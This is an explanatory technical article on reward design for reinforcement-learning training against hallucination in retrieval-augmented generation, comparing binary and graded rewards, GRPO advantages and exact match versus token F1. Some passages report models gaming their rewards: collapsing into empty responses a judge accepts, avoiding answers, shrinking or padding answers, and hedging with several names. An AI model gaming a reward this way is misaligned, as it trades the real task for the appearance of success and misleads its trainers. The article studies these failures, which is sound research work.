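# Graded rewards and training without reference answers, against hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation

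## What is trained, and what does the reward measure?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a large language model writes its answer with those documents added to its input. Engineers turned to RAG because a model's own knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and because models often make fluent but false statements about things outside that knowledge. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the system searches once and answers once. Newer systems let the model decide when to search and what to search for, sometimes over many rounds.

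In retrieval-augmented generation, a hallucination is a statement in a response that its evidence contradicts or does not support. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) faults both outputs that conflict with their sources and outputs that go beyond them. Retrieval reduces false statements but does not eliminate them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search in several rounds, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval, contrary to their vendors' claims. According to the survey, this can happen when the documents are on topic but lack the needed fact, when they contradict one another, or when the model overlooks material in the middle of a long input.

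One remedy is further training by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's responses a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training raises whatever the reward measures, so the choice of what to measure matters a great deal.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

*Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. A user asks whether the earnings per share of Kweichow Moutai, a liquor maker, met expectations. The retrieved document gives earnings per share of 70.86 yuan as of 31 March 2025. The model, Qwen3-8B, repeats the figure but dates it 15 May 2025. The company, measure and amount are correct, but the wrong date makes the statement false, because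 earnings per share change every quarter.

This is a failure of faithfulness, which means agreement between a response and the documents the model received, whether or not those documents are true. Factual correctness means agreement with the world, or in practice with reliable outside sources. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) makes the same distinction between faithfulness and factuality hallucinations, and notes that the supplied documents may conflict with what a model learned in training. When they do, a model that answers from its training instead of the documents can be unfaithful but correct.

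Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the two criteria formally. They treat a response as a set of claims and compare each claim with a reference text:

- A response fails on faithfulness if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support.
- A response fails on factual correctness if it contains at least one claim that the reference contradicts, or at least one specific claim, such as a date, name or number, that is untrue.

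The criteria agree on most simple cases. They diverge when a response gives the right answer and adds a true detail that the reference lacks. Such a response is factually correct but unfaithful. Valjakka and colleagues study questions with short reference answers, where a strict faithfulness test penalises good elaborations, but they accept that faithfulness is often the intended target for RAG. If the retrieved documents replace the reference answer in these definitions, the criteria can also diverge the other way, because a response that copies an error from its documents is faithful but false.

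The Moutai figure shows that a response can be faithful to the retrieved document and still mislead. Kweichow Moutai's first-quarter report, *2025 年第一季度报告* (2025), gives basic earnings per share of 21.38 yuan, up from 19.16 yuan a year earlier. The summary of its annual report, *2024 年年度报告摘要* (2025), gives 68.64 yuan for the whole of 2024. Replacing the first quarter of 2024 with the first quarter of 2025 gives 68.64 − 19.16 + 21.38 = 70.86, so the number in the retrieved document matches earnings per share over the twelve months to 31 March 2025. A response that gave this number with the correct date would be faithful, but a reader who took it for the latest quarter's earnings would overestimate them more than threefold. A reward that compares responses with the documents cannot detect this problem.

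Yin and colleagues reward faithfulness. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) rewards factual correctness. Its model answers from memory, and a second model, the verifier, checks the answer against web pages that the first model never receives. Success with one reward is therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

The kind of document matters too. Yin and colleagues take one of their two test sets from *BizFinBench* (2025), a collection of Chinese financial tasks. The set's 1,461 items ask a model to describe financial data in prose, and the printed example is a table of a bank's daily share-price movements. Nearly every claim in such a description pairs a number with a date, which probably makes it easier to check than a claim in a medical summary or a legal memo.

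### Training with a reward

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy: for any prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response. Here the prompt is the question together with its documents. Write x for the prompt, y for a response, r(x, y) for the reward, π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start. Chen and colleagues give the usual objective, which is to find the π that maximises

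E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

E stands for the average over prompts and over the responses that π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀ and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly the reward is reduced for this drift. Without the penalty, training could severely damage a model's general abilities for a slightly higher reward. Chen and colleagues set β at 0.001 for a model with eight billion parameters and at 0.003 for one with four billion. Some methods omit the penalty, including DAPO, a recipe for training models on long chains of reasoning. Lin and colleagues mention that its designers dropped the penalty because such models have to move far from where they began.

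Most of the work discussed here pursues this objective with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional model, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO omits this model and instead compares each response's score with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. One round of training runs as follows.

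1. The current model produces a group of responses to one prompt. Yin and colleagues use eight; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. The reward function scores each response.
3. The training program converts each score into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable.

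The program then moves on to new prompts and samples responses from the updated model. The model learns only from differences among its own attempts and is never shown a correct response.

Suppose that the reward is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other, and that four responses in a group of eight are acceptable. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each acceptable response has an advantage of +1 and each of the rest has −1. If only one of the eight is acceptable, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33. The acceptable response then has an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven have about −0.38 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages in lopsided groups, where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. If all eight responses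 score the same, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the differences between rewards within a group drive the update, regardless of how many responses were wrong.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. If a response with four true statements and one false one has a negative advantage, the update makes the wording of all five less likely. A more detailed reward can change the size and sometimes the direction of the update, but as long as it ends in one number per response, the update still applies to the whole response rather than to the false statement alone. Over many samples, training can still have the intended effect, because wording that recurs in good responses gains more probability than it loses.

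A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than a set proportion in one step, and the KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from the starting model, π₀. The formula that Yin and colleagues print has no clipping, and its KL term compares the model with the version that generated the current samples instead of with π₀. If their code follows this formula, the penalty limits the size of each step but does not keep the model near its starting point over a long run.

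### Two objections and two separate choices

According to Yin and colleagues, earlier uses of reinforcement learning in RAG typically rely on binary rewards derived from reference answers written by people. A program scores the model's answer against the reference answer and gives one of two values, usually 1 or 0. Yin and colleagues argue that manual annotation of answers "incurs high labeling costs" and that a reward with only two values is too coarse to give training "a stable optimization direction".

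The complaints about cost and stability are made together, but they concern different design choices. Cost depends on whether the system's output is compared with an annotator's answer or with documents the system has already retrieved. Stability, if the objection holds, depends on how many values the reward can take. A designer can make each choice independently, and published methods cover all four combinations.

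*Search-R1* (2025) trains a model to alternate between reasoning and calling a search engine, using a binary reward and reference answers. The survey *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025) describes this reward as the correctness of the final answer against a ground truth. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference after a program normalizes capitalization, punctuation and similar details, and 0 otherwise.

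*R1-Searcher* (2025) also trains a model to search, in two stages, and needs reference answers just as much. In the stage that scores answers, however, its reward is token F1, which measures the word overlap between answer and reference on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a graded reward, meaning one with more than two values. If the reference is "31 March 2025" and the model answers "15 May 2025", exact match gives 0, but token F1 gives one third because one of the three words matches, even though the date is wrong. Yin and colleagues cite *R1-Searcher* among the methods they criticise. Their objection about cost fully applies to it, but they also describe the rewards as binary, which token F1 is not.

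Chen and colleagues keep the binary reward but score responses without a reference answer. A response earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction with the web pages, and 0 if it finds any. Their preparation still relied partly on references, because they used a stored response to each prompt to find those pages beforehand. Yin and colleagues also drop the reference answer, but they use a graded reward that falls as the number of wrong claims in a response rises.

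| | With reference answers | Without reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | *Search-R1*: exact match | Chen and colleagues: no contradiction with web pages |
| Graded reward | *R1-Searcher*: token F1 | Yin and colleagues: number of wrong claims |

*Search-R1* and the method of Yin and colleagues differ both in whether the reward is graded and in whether it uses reference answers, so comparing them could not show which difference affected the results. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem in one experiment by comparing their graded reward with a binary one that also works without references. The binary reward is 1 if the response contains no factual errors and 0 otherwise.

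Four imaginary responses to one question illustrate how that no-error reward behaves. The unit of counting is the atomic claim, the smallest statement in a response that a verifier can check on its own. Responses A, B and C make five claims each, with no errors in A, one in B and four in C. Response D makes a single claim, which is right. If the four form one GRPO group, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

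| Response | Claims | Wrong claims | No-error reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Response B, which has one error, gets the same downward push as response C, which is mostly false. Response D has a fifth of response A's content but gets the same upward push, so a model could raise its reward by saying less. Only the tie between B and C arises because the reward has two values. A and D tie because the rule checks only for errors, not for how much a response contains, so a graded reward that just deducted points for each wrong claim would also give them equal scores.

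## Why can a right-or-wrong reward make training unstable?

Yin and colleagues object that binary rewards give training no stable direction, but they do not define stability. Researchers use the word for at least four problems:

- a noisy reward curve, in which the average reward jumps up and down from one update to the next;
- slow convergence, in which the model improves but needs many updates to do so;
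- collapse of the policy, in which responses become nearly identical or accuracy falls sharply;
- spread between random seeds, in which runs that differ only in their random choices end at different levels.

A run can have one of these problems without the others. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to make a small language model forget selected topics. The binary reward was 1 if a response contained no forbidden term, and the graded reward fell exponentially with the number of such terms. Training with the graded reward reached similar forgetting up to three times faster. After 1,500 steps, however, the scores on fill-in-the-blank questions were 0.379 with the graded reward and 0.372 with the binary one, where lower is better. Training with the binary reward was slower but did not collapse. By contrast, *Stable-MM-R1* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026)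 trained models to reason about images and text, and its GRPO and DAPO runs improved at first, then often lost both variety and accuracy after about step 250 of 400.

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B once with their graded reward and once with the no-error reward. With the graded reward, the reward curve was smoother and levelled off within 2,000 steps, and the resulting model scored higher on faithfulness. They report no repeat runs with other seeds, so chance could account for some of the difference.

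The difference in smoothness also arises partly because the two curves plot different quantities, and a binary reward varies more. For responses A to D above, the standard deviation is 0.5 under the no-error reward and 0.33 under claim precision, a simple graded reward equal to the share of a response's claims that are right. Based on the training settings, each update seems to have used only two prompts, or 16 responses in total. If half of all responses are free of errors, the average no-error reward over 16 independent responses has a standard deviation of 0.125, even if the model does not change.

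### Groups with equal rewards

A binary reward can also weaken the learning signal itself, because a group whose rewards are all equal has no effect on the update, apart from any KL penalty. Let p be the probability that a response to a given prompt is acceptable, and G the number of responses in the group. If the responses are independent, all of them are acceptable with probability p^G and none is with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a group with equal rewards is therefore

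p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight responses, the probability that all are right or all are wrong is about 0.008 when p, the chance that a single response is right, is 0.5, and about 0.66 when p is 0.05. This probability is the same for p and 1 − p, so a prompt that the model answers correctly 95% of the time is as uninformative as one that it answers correctly 5% of the time.

The average success rate over a whole training set can hide how many groups will have equal rewards. Suppose that half of the prompts have a success rate of 5% and the other half 95%. The average is 50%, but two thirds of the groups will have equal rewards, whereas very few would if every prompt had a success rate of 50%. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that such variation between prompts can only raise the share of equal groups. They call the resulting loss of signal gradient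 starvation. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that a batch of responses implies for the model's weights.

Equal groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 59% of 16,882 training steps in a GRPO run on mathematics problems with eight responses per group. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as accuracy stopped improving. As the model improves, more groups become entirely correct, which leaves less signal to train on.

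This wastes computation and makes updates less reliable. *DAPO* (2025) explains that equal groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, reduce the effective number of prompts in a batch. This makes the gradient smaller and more variable from batch to batch. With two prompts per update, as Yin and colleagues appear to have used, one equal group removes half of the training signal.

The groups that remain can be lopsided. If a share p̂ of the responses in a group is acceptable, the mean reward is p̂ and the standard deviation is √(p̂(1 − p̂)). Substituting these into the formula for the advantage gives the values that Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive:

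- each acceptable response has an advantage of √((1 − p̂)/p̂);
- each unacceptable response has an advantage of −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)).

A lone success in a group of 64 has an advantage of about 7.9, three times as large as in a group of eight. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that as a model nears perfection, its few remaining failures receive increasingly large negative advantages. A lopsided group does not dominate the batch, because the advantages of its successes, averaged over all its responses, come to only √(p̂(1 − p̂)), which is largest when half succeed. But when a group has only one success, that response receives all of the group's positive advantage. If it succeeded by luck, or because the verifier missed an error, training strongly reinforces a mistake.

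### Why long answers suffer most

A response passes the no-error test only if every claim in it is right. If each claim independently has a 0.95 probability of being right, a response with n claims passes with probability 0.95^n.

| Claims per response | Probability of no errors | Probability that eight responses get equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 13% |
| 20 | 36% | 3% |
| 60 | 5% | 69% |

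A binary reward works well for the 20-claim answers because successes and failures are both common. At 60 claims, the model is just as accurate per claim, but most groups contain no successes and so provide no training signal. In practice, one misread table can spoil several claims, so errors cluster and long answers probably pass somewhat more often than this calculation implies.

Response length magnifies the verifier's errors in the same way. A verifier that wrongly rejects 1% of correct claims will reject about 18% of fully correct responses with 20 claims and 45% of those with 60.

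The answers that Yin and colleagues studied were not in the worst range. Before training, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 13.4 claims on one test set and 10.8 on the other. GPT-4o graded each answer 100, 60 or 0, and the average grades were 86.5 and 90.2. For these averages, roughly two thirds to nine tenths of the answers must have been fully correct. If the training questions were similar, most groups whose answers all got the same reward would have been entirely right, not entirely wrong.

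### What partial credit changes

Under claim precision, responses A to D score 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 1. The mean is 0.75, and the advantages change as follows.

| Response | Right claims | No-error reward: advantage | Claim precision | Claim precision: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | +1 | 1 | +0.76 |
| B | 4 of 5 | −1 | 0.8 | +0.15 |
| C | 1 of 5 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.68 |
| D | 1 of 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.76 |

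Training now distinguishes B from C and pushes down only C. If all eight responses to a hard question contain errors, the graded reward can still rank them, so the model can learn from the group. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this effect on mathematics. When fewer than half of the attempts at a problem succeeded, it broke the problem into sub-questions and gave credit for each correct step in order. Average accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 55.8% when only the final answer was rewarded. The sub-questions also guided the model through the problem during training, so partial credit may not explain the whole gain.

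However, B has a positive advantage, so training makes a response with a false claim more likely. This happens in any group where every response has errors and the scores differ, because some response must score above the average. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, measured the effect while training a model to judge which of two solutions was correct. The reward had four levels, from −2 to 1, with negative values for wrong judgements. In one early batch, 18% of responses were wrong but had a positive advantage. One of them scored −1 in a group with an average of −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125 before any division by the standard deviation.

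Their remedy is to compare each response with the group average or a fixed pass mark, whichever is higher. With a pass mark of 0.9 and no division by the standard deviation, the advantages of A to D would be +0.1, −0.1, −0.7 and +0.1, so training would no longer reinforce B. The measured benefit was small. Models trained on coding problems rose from 60.2% to 61.7% on mathematics but fell from 67.1% to 65.5% on coding.

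Partial credit for claims also leaves one kind of equal group unchanged. If all eight responses are free of errors, they all have a claim precision of 1, and a reward that counts errors also scores them equally. Such groups were probably the more common kind of equal group in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, so starvation is a doubtful explanation for their result unless errors were concentrated on a few hard questions. The distinction between slightly wrong and very wrong responses in mixed groups is a more likely explanation.

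### Small differences, large advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number, or shifting them all by the same amount, leaves the advantages unchanged. The rewards (0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81) therefore produce the same advantages as (0, 0, 0, 1), which are −0.58 for the first three responses and +1.73 for the fourth. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes a negligible difference here.) A gap of 0.01 can arise when a verifier misjudges one claim in a response that contains 100, and training then treats this error as a clear success.

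*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that scoring models in image generation gave similar pictures almost identical scores. Normalisation magnified these small gaps, so training pushed the model strongly towards pictures that had scored only slightly higher. The paper calls this an illusory advantage. *GOPO* (2026) keeps only the order of the scores, which does not solve the problem. It gives the best response in a group an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the others equally spaced values in between. Four responses whose scores differ only by noise would still receive 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2.

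Two experiments in 2026 produced collapse in this way. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The main reward was for completing the task, with a small graded bonus for predicting what the agent would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, only the small reward terms differed, and normalisation made those differences count as much as differences in task success. At every bonus weight tested, from 0.01 to 0.1, the agents ended with almost perfect predictions and a success rate of 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate back to that of agents trained without the bonus.

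Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer minus a penalty of up to 0.3 for length. Among wrong answers, the shortest therefore scored best. In four runs, accuracy fell from about 72% to between 0% and 25% after 40 steps, and responses shrank to a few words. When Yu ignored groups in which all answers were right or all were wrong, accuracy ended at 75%. Removing the division by the standard deviation or reversing the penalty to favour long wrong answers also prevented the collapse, though each change was tested in a single run.

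The graded part of the reward in both experiments measured something other than the goal, whereas claim precision does measure the goal. A reward that falls with the number of wrong claims is riskier, because among flawed answers it favours those that claim less. Yin and colleagues add a separate reward for informativeness to counter this. Chen and colleagues stopped their runs with a graded reward for factual correctness at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, because the model's general abilities were deteriorating.

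Verifier errors also affect binary rewards. If a verifier wrongly rejects one of eight perfect responses, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that random ones mostly slow learning down. If a verifier accepts a share *a* of bad responses and rejects a share *b* of good ones, the average difference in reward between good and bad responses is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. Learning continues as long as this factor is positive.

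Accepting bad responses does more harm than rejecting good ones. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with a clean binary reward, 47.8% when the verifier rejected 10% of good responses and 46.8% when it accepted 10% of bad ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested heavier noise on programming problems, with five runs per setting. Gupta and Joshi report 20.8% with a clean reward. With the factor at 0.3, the result fell to 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. If the error rates are known, a correction can recover much of the loss. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), corrected training stayed close to clean training with 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections.

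Reward errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten training runs with a binary judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. A reward for making no errors can fail the same way even with a perfect verifier, because an empty response contains no false claims.

### Remedies that keep a binary reward

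The simplest way to reduce starvation without partial credit is to sample more responses to each prompt. At a success rate of 5%, the probability that all responses get the same reward falls from 66% with eight responses to 44% with 16 and 4% with 64. The compute needed to generate and check responses rises in proportion, which matters when each check involves many claims and long documents.

*DAPO* instead uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. In its tests on a competition mathematics exam, plain GRPO scored 30%. A series of other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling brought it to 50%. The extra sampling takes more computation, and in one of Yu's runs, 29 of 40 steps needed a second round of generation. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found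 that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about step 75.

Discarding groups also changes which questions the model is trained on. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and proposes drawing more responses to hard prompts instead. In RAG, a no-error reward with dynamic sampling would tend to drop the questions that need the longest answers, because those most often produce groups in which every response contains an error.

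As a third remedy, Nie and colleagues compare each reward with a fixed value instead of the group average, so that every acceptable response has an advantage of +1 and every other response −1. Even when all the responses in a group are wrong, training then makes them less likely, which on average moves probability towards acceptable ones. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on GSM8K and measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

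| Responses per group | Group average | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% (7 seeds) | 73.8% (7 seeds) |
| 8 | 81.7% (7 seeds) | 85.8% (5 seeds) |

The untrained model scored 25.5%, so it learned almost nothing from the standard method with four responses per group. In a logged run, all the responses within a group received the same reward in 69% of groups. Doubling the group size removed most of the disadvantage, as the formula predicts, although the two set-ups also differed in maximum response length.

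The 45-point gap with four responses per group probably overstates the difference in mathematical ability. In a separate test on 200 problems, with randomly sampled answers of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model scored 81.4%. Training raised the score to 85.3% with the group average and 93.2% with the fixed reference. Much of the 45-point gap may therefore come from learning to finish an answer in the expected format and length. The fixed reference also showed no advantage on a harder set of problems, where models trained with eight responses per group averaged 29.3% with the fixed reference and 32.3% with the group average.

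The fixed reference also increased the spread between seeds. With four responses per group, its runs on GSM8K ended between 64.6% and 90.1%. The runs with the group average were the most consistent, ending between 26.5% and 30.6%, but they had barely learned.

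## Does partial credit train better when reference answers are available?

When every question has a reference answer, researchers can change the scoring rule while keeping the questions, references and search engine the same. Any difference between the trained models then comes from the rule or from chance. Several groups have compared exact match (EM) with token F1 this way, and their results conflict.

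### How the two rules score an answer

EM accepts only an answer identical to a reference after normalisation, which usually removes the articles "a", "an" and "the" as well as capitals and punctuation. Token F1 normalises the text in the same way and then measures the overlap in words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

This score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If a question has several references, the program keeps the highest score.

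*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of who defined the functions of management as POSDCORB, an acronym for planning, organising and other executive tasks. The reference answer is "Luther Gulick". Six possible answers would score as follows.

| Answer | EM | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Luther Gulick | 1 | 1 |
| Luther Halsey Gulick | 0 | 0.80 |
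| Gulick | 0 | 0.67 |
| The term was coined by Luther Gulick | 0 | 0.50 |
| Luther Burbank | 0 | 0.50 |
| Henri Fayol | 0 | 0 |

The first four answers name the right person, but EM marks three of them wrong. F1 gives those three partial credit, yet it scores the full sentence no higher than "Luther Burbank", which names a different person. Replacing EM with F1 therefore separates near misses from complete failures and also reduces the penalty for correct answers that are worded differently. If a model trains better with F1, either change could be the reason.

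Token F1 also rewards hedging. Suppose a model is unsure between two names of equal length with no words in common, each equally likely to be right. Giving one name scores 0.5 on average under both EM and F1. Giving both names scores 0 under EM but about 0.67 under F1, whichever name is right. More generally, listing both raises the expected F1 score whenever the less likely name is more than half as likely to be right as the other.

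Neither rule compares the answer with the retrieved documents, so the experiments below measure accuracy, not hallucination. In another example from Xu and colleagues, the question is when the first Curious George book came out. The retrieved article gives 1941, but the reference answer is 1939. A model that answered "1941" would be faithful to its document but score 0 under both rules.

### Earlier systems were not all binary

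Like *R1-Searcher*, *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards token F1, and Yin and colleagues criticise both systems as too coarse. *ReSearch* used GRPO to train models to alternate between reasoning and searching. The reward is the F1 score if it is above zero. An answer that shares no words with the reference earns 0.1 if the response follows the required format and 0 if it does not.

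*Search-R1* uses exact match (EM) as its reward. It has no separate reward for format because the trained model already followed the format well. F1 had become common by February 2026, when Yin and colleagues published their criticism. Xu and colleagues describe relying on F1 as close to standard in systems that search over several rounds.

This change can be hard to see in published scores. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to search, using a second language model in place of the search engine. It compared its method with *Search-R1* but used F1 as the reward for both, so its *Search-R1* scores don't show how well training with an EM reward works.

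### Results with larger models

*R1-Searcher* compared the two rewards on a model with seven billion parameters and found F1 better by up to 52.6% in relative terms. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* notes that this comparison was a small side experiment with one random seed.

Xu and colleagues found the reverse. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to train Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on two sets of questions, and tested them on seven. A third reward, F1+, subtracts 0.1 from the F1 score if the model never searches and another 0.1 if it gives no answer. The table shows averages over the seven test sets.

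| Model | Training reward | Test score: EM | Test score: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | EM | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| 7 billion | F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| 7 billion | F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 |
| 3 billion | EM | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| 3 billion | F1 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| 3 billion | F1 with penalties | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training with plain F1 gave a lower average F1 score than training with EM, although the difference for the smaller model was only 0.002. In some cases, training with F1 did better. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, the larger model scored 0.392 after training with F1 and 0.360 with EM.

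During training with F1, the score fell sharply because the model began to avoid answering. The share of questions it answered fell at the same time, while its accuracy on those it did answer stayed fairly steady. Adding the penalties stopped the collapse in both models.

Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward giving zero to both missing and wrong answers. This explanation is incomplete, because EM does the same and gives zero to more answers. Any given answer scores at least as high under F1 as under EM, and a missing answer scores zero under both, so the incentive not to answer should be no stronger under F1.

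Answer avoidance also occurred with EM. When Xu and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to reason after each new piece of information, training with EM became unstable and collapsed. In the Curious George example, which comes from this experiment, the collapsed model found the article, repeated "1941" many times in its reasoning and never gave a final answer. The runs in the table used a shorter prompt that did not ask for explicit reasoning.

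Comparing EM alone with F1 plus penalties doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit either, because Xu and colleagues report no run that combines EM with the same penalties. Some of the gain may come from the penalties alone.

The gain also varied with the training algorithm. Xu and colleagues trained the same models with REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't use PPO's additional model for predicting rewards. EM gave averages of 0.425 for the larger model and 0.328 for the smaller one, and F1 with penalties gave 0.442 and 0.331. (The paper prints 0.437 instead of 0.425, but that is the mean of two category averages; 0.425, like the other figures, is the mean over the seven test sets.) The advantage of F1 with penalties was thus 0.017 and 0.003 with REINFORCE, compared with 0.007 and 0.024 with PPO. Each setting has only one score, so chance could explain differences of this size.

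### Answer length

In the first 250 steps, before any collapse, answers in the F1 run were on average about 18% longer than those in the EM run. Hedging or harmless additions, such as a middle name, could explain the difference, and Xu and colleagues do not separate the two.

Sun and colleagues report the opposite problem, though without figures. In preliminary experiments with a reward they call exact match, the model wrote excessively long answers to raise its chance of including the right one, so they switched to F1.

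A strict EM reward could not encourage this behaviour, because a single extra word makes an answer fail. The description fits a looser rule that accepts any answer containing the reference. "Luther Gulick, Henri Fayol or Luther Burbank" would score 1 under that rule, 0.44 under F1 and 0 under strict EM. Sun and colleagues define exact match strictly when they evaluate their models, but they do not define the rule used in the reward they abandoned. Their observation is good evidence against rewarding any answer that contains the reference, but weak evidence against EM as *Search-R1* uses it.

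### Results with a small model

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* has the comparison with the most repeat runs. It used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue, a difficult set of questions that each require linking two to four facts. The three rewards were EM, plain F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a well-formed answer, as in *ReSearch*. Each reward had three runs, and runs with the same seed saw the questions in the same order.

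The table gives average EM scores on seven test sets. Each is the best result within the first 180 training steps, the longest period that all nine runs completed. The untrained model scored 0.092.

| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| F1 with 0.1 minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

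EM came last with every seed. It also came last on average when the test score was F1 or whether the answer contained the reference, so the choice of test score does not explain the result.

Three seeds are still few. If the reward made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would come last at all three seeds about 4% of the time, and any one of the three rewards would do so 11% of the time. The researchers also used the test questions to pick each run's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which inflates all the scores. They judge that only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and EM at seed 44 is clearly larger than this effect.

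That gap shrank with more training. The run with seed 44 continued to step 310, where EM reached 0.318. The best scores over the full run were 0.352 for F1 and 0.309 for F1 with the minimum. The results therefore support slower learning with EM more than a worse final score.

### Weak signal or unstable training?

EM seems to have given a weak training signal. At every seed, the EM run had the smallest average gradient, meaning that its batches implied smaller changes to the model's weights. Gradients stayed within bounds in all nine runs, and none diverged.

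The likely cause is groups in which every response gets the same reward. In the first ten steps at seed 44, under 5% of responses matched the reference exactly. With five responses per group and equally hard questions, about 79% of groups would contain no match and so provide no signal under EM. At the later match rate of about 21%, the share would be 31%. Questions differ in difficulty, so the true shares were probably higher, but the researchers did not record them. They note that larger groups might have helped as much as partial credit did.

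Other measures of stability give mixed results. Relative to its average, the training reward fluctuated about twice as much under EM as under F1 with the minimum from step 50 on. But one run with plain F1 had the noisiest test results of any run with the same seed, with a deep drop between steps 130 and 190.

Average reward was a poor guide to accuracy, because F1 with the minimum also rewards well-formed wrong answers. At seed 44, it reached the highest average reward, 0.358, compared with 0.216 for EM, but its best exact-match rate in training was slightly lower, at 20.5% compared with 21.6%.

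He, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case of a missing signal in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about long past conversations, using GRPO with four responses per group, the most that fitted on their single graphics processor. With EM, the answer reward was zero at every step for several hundred steps, leaving only a small formatting bonus. After they switched to F1, the average answer reward was 0.23 by the fifth step.

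He and colleagues blame the small groups, but the wording of the answers probably mattered more. If even one response in a few hundred had matched the reference exactly, several hundred steps with at least four responses each should have produced some exact matches. When asked which music service a user had been using, one of their trained models replied with a 14-word sentence that correctly named Spotify. The reference was the single word "Spotify", so the reply would earn 0 under EM and about 0.13 under F1.

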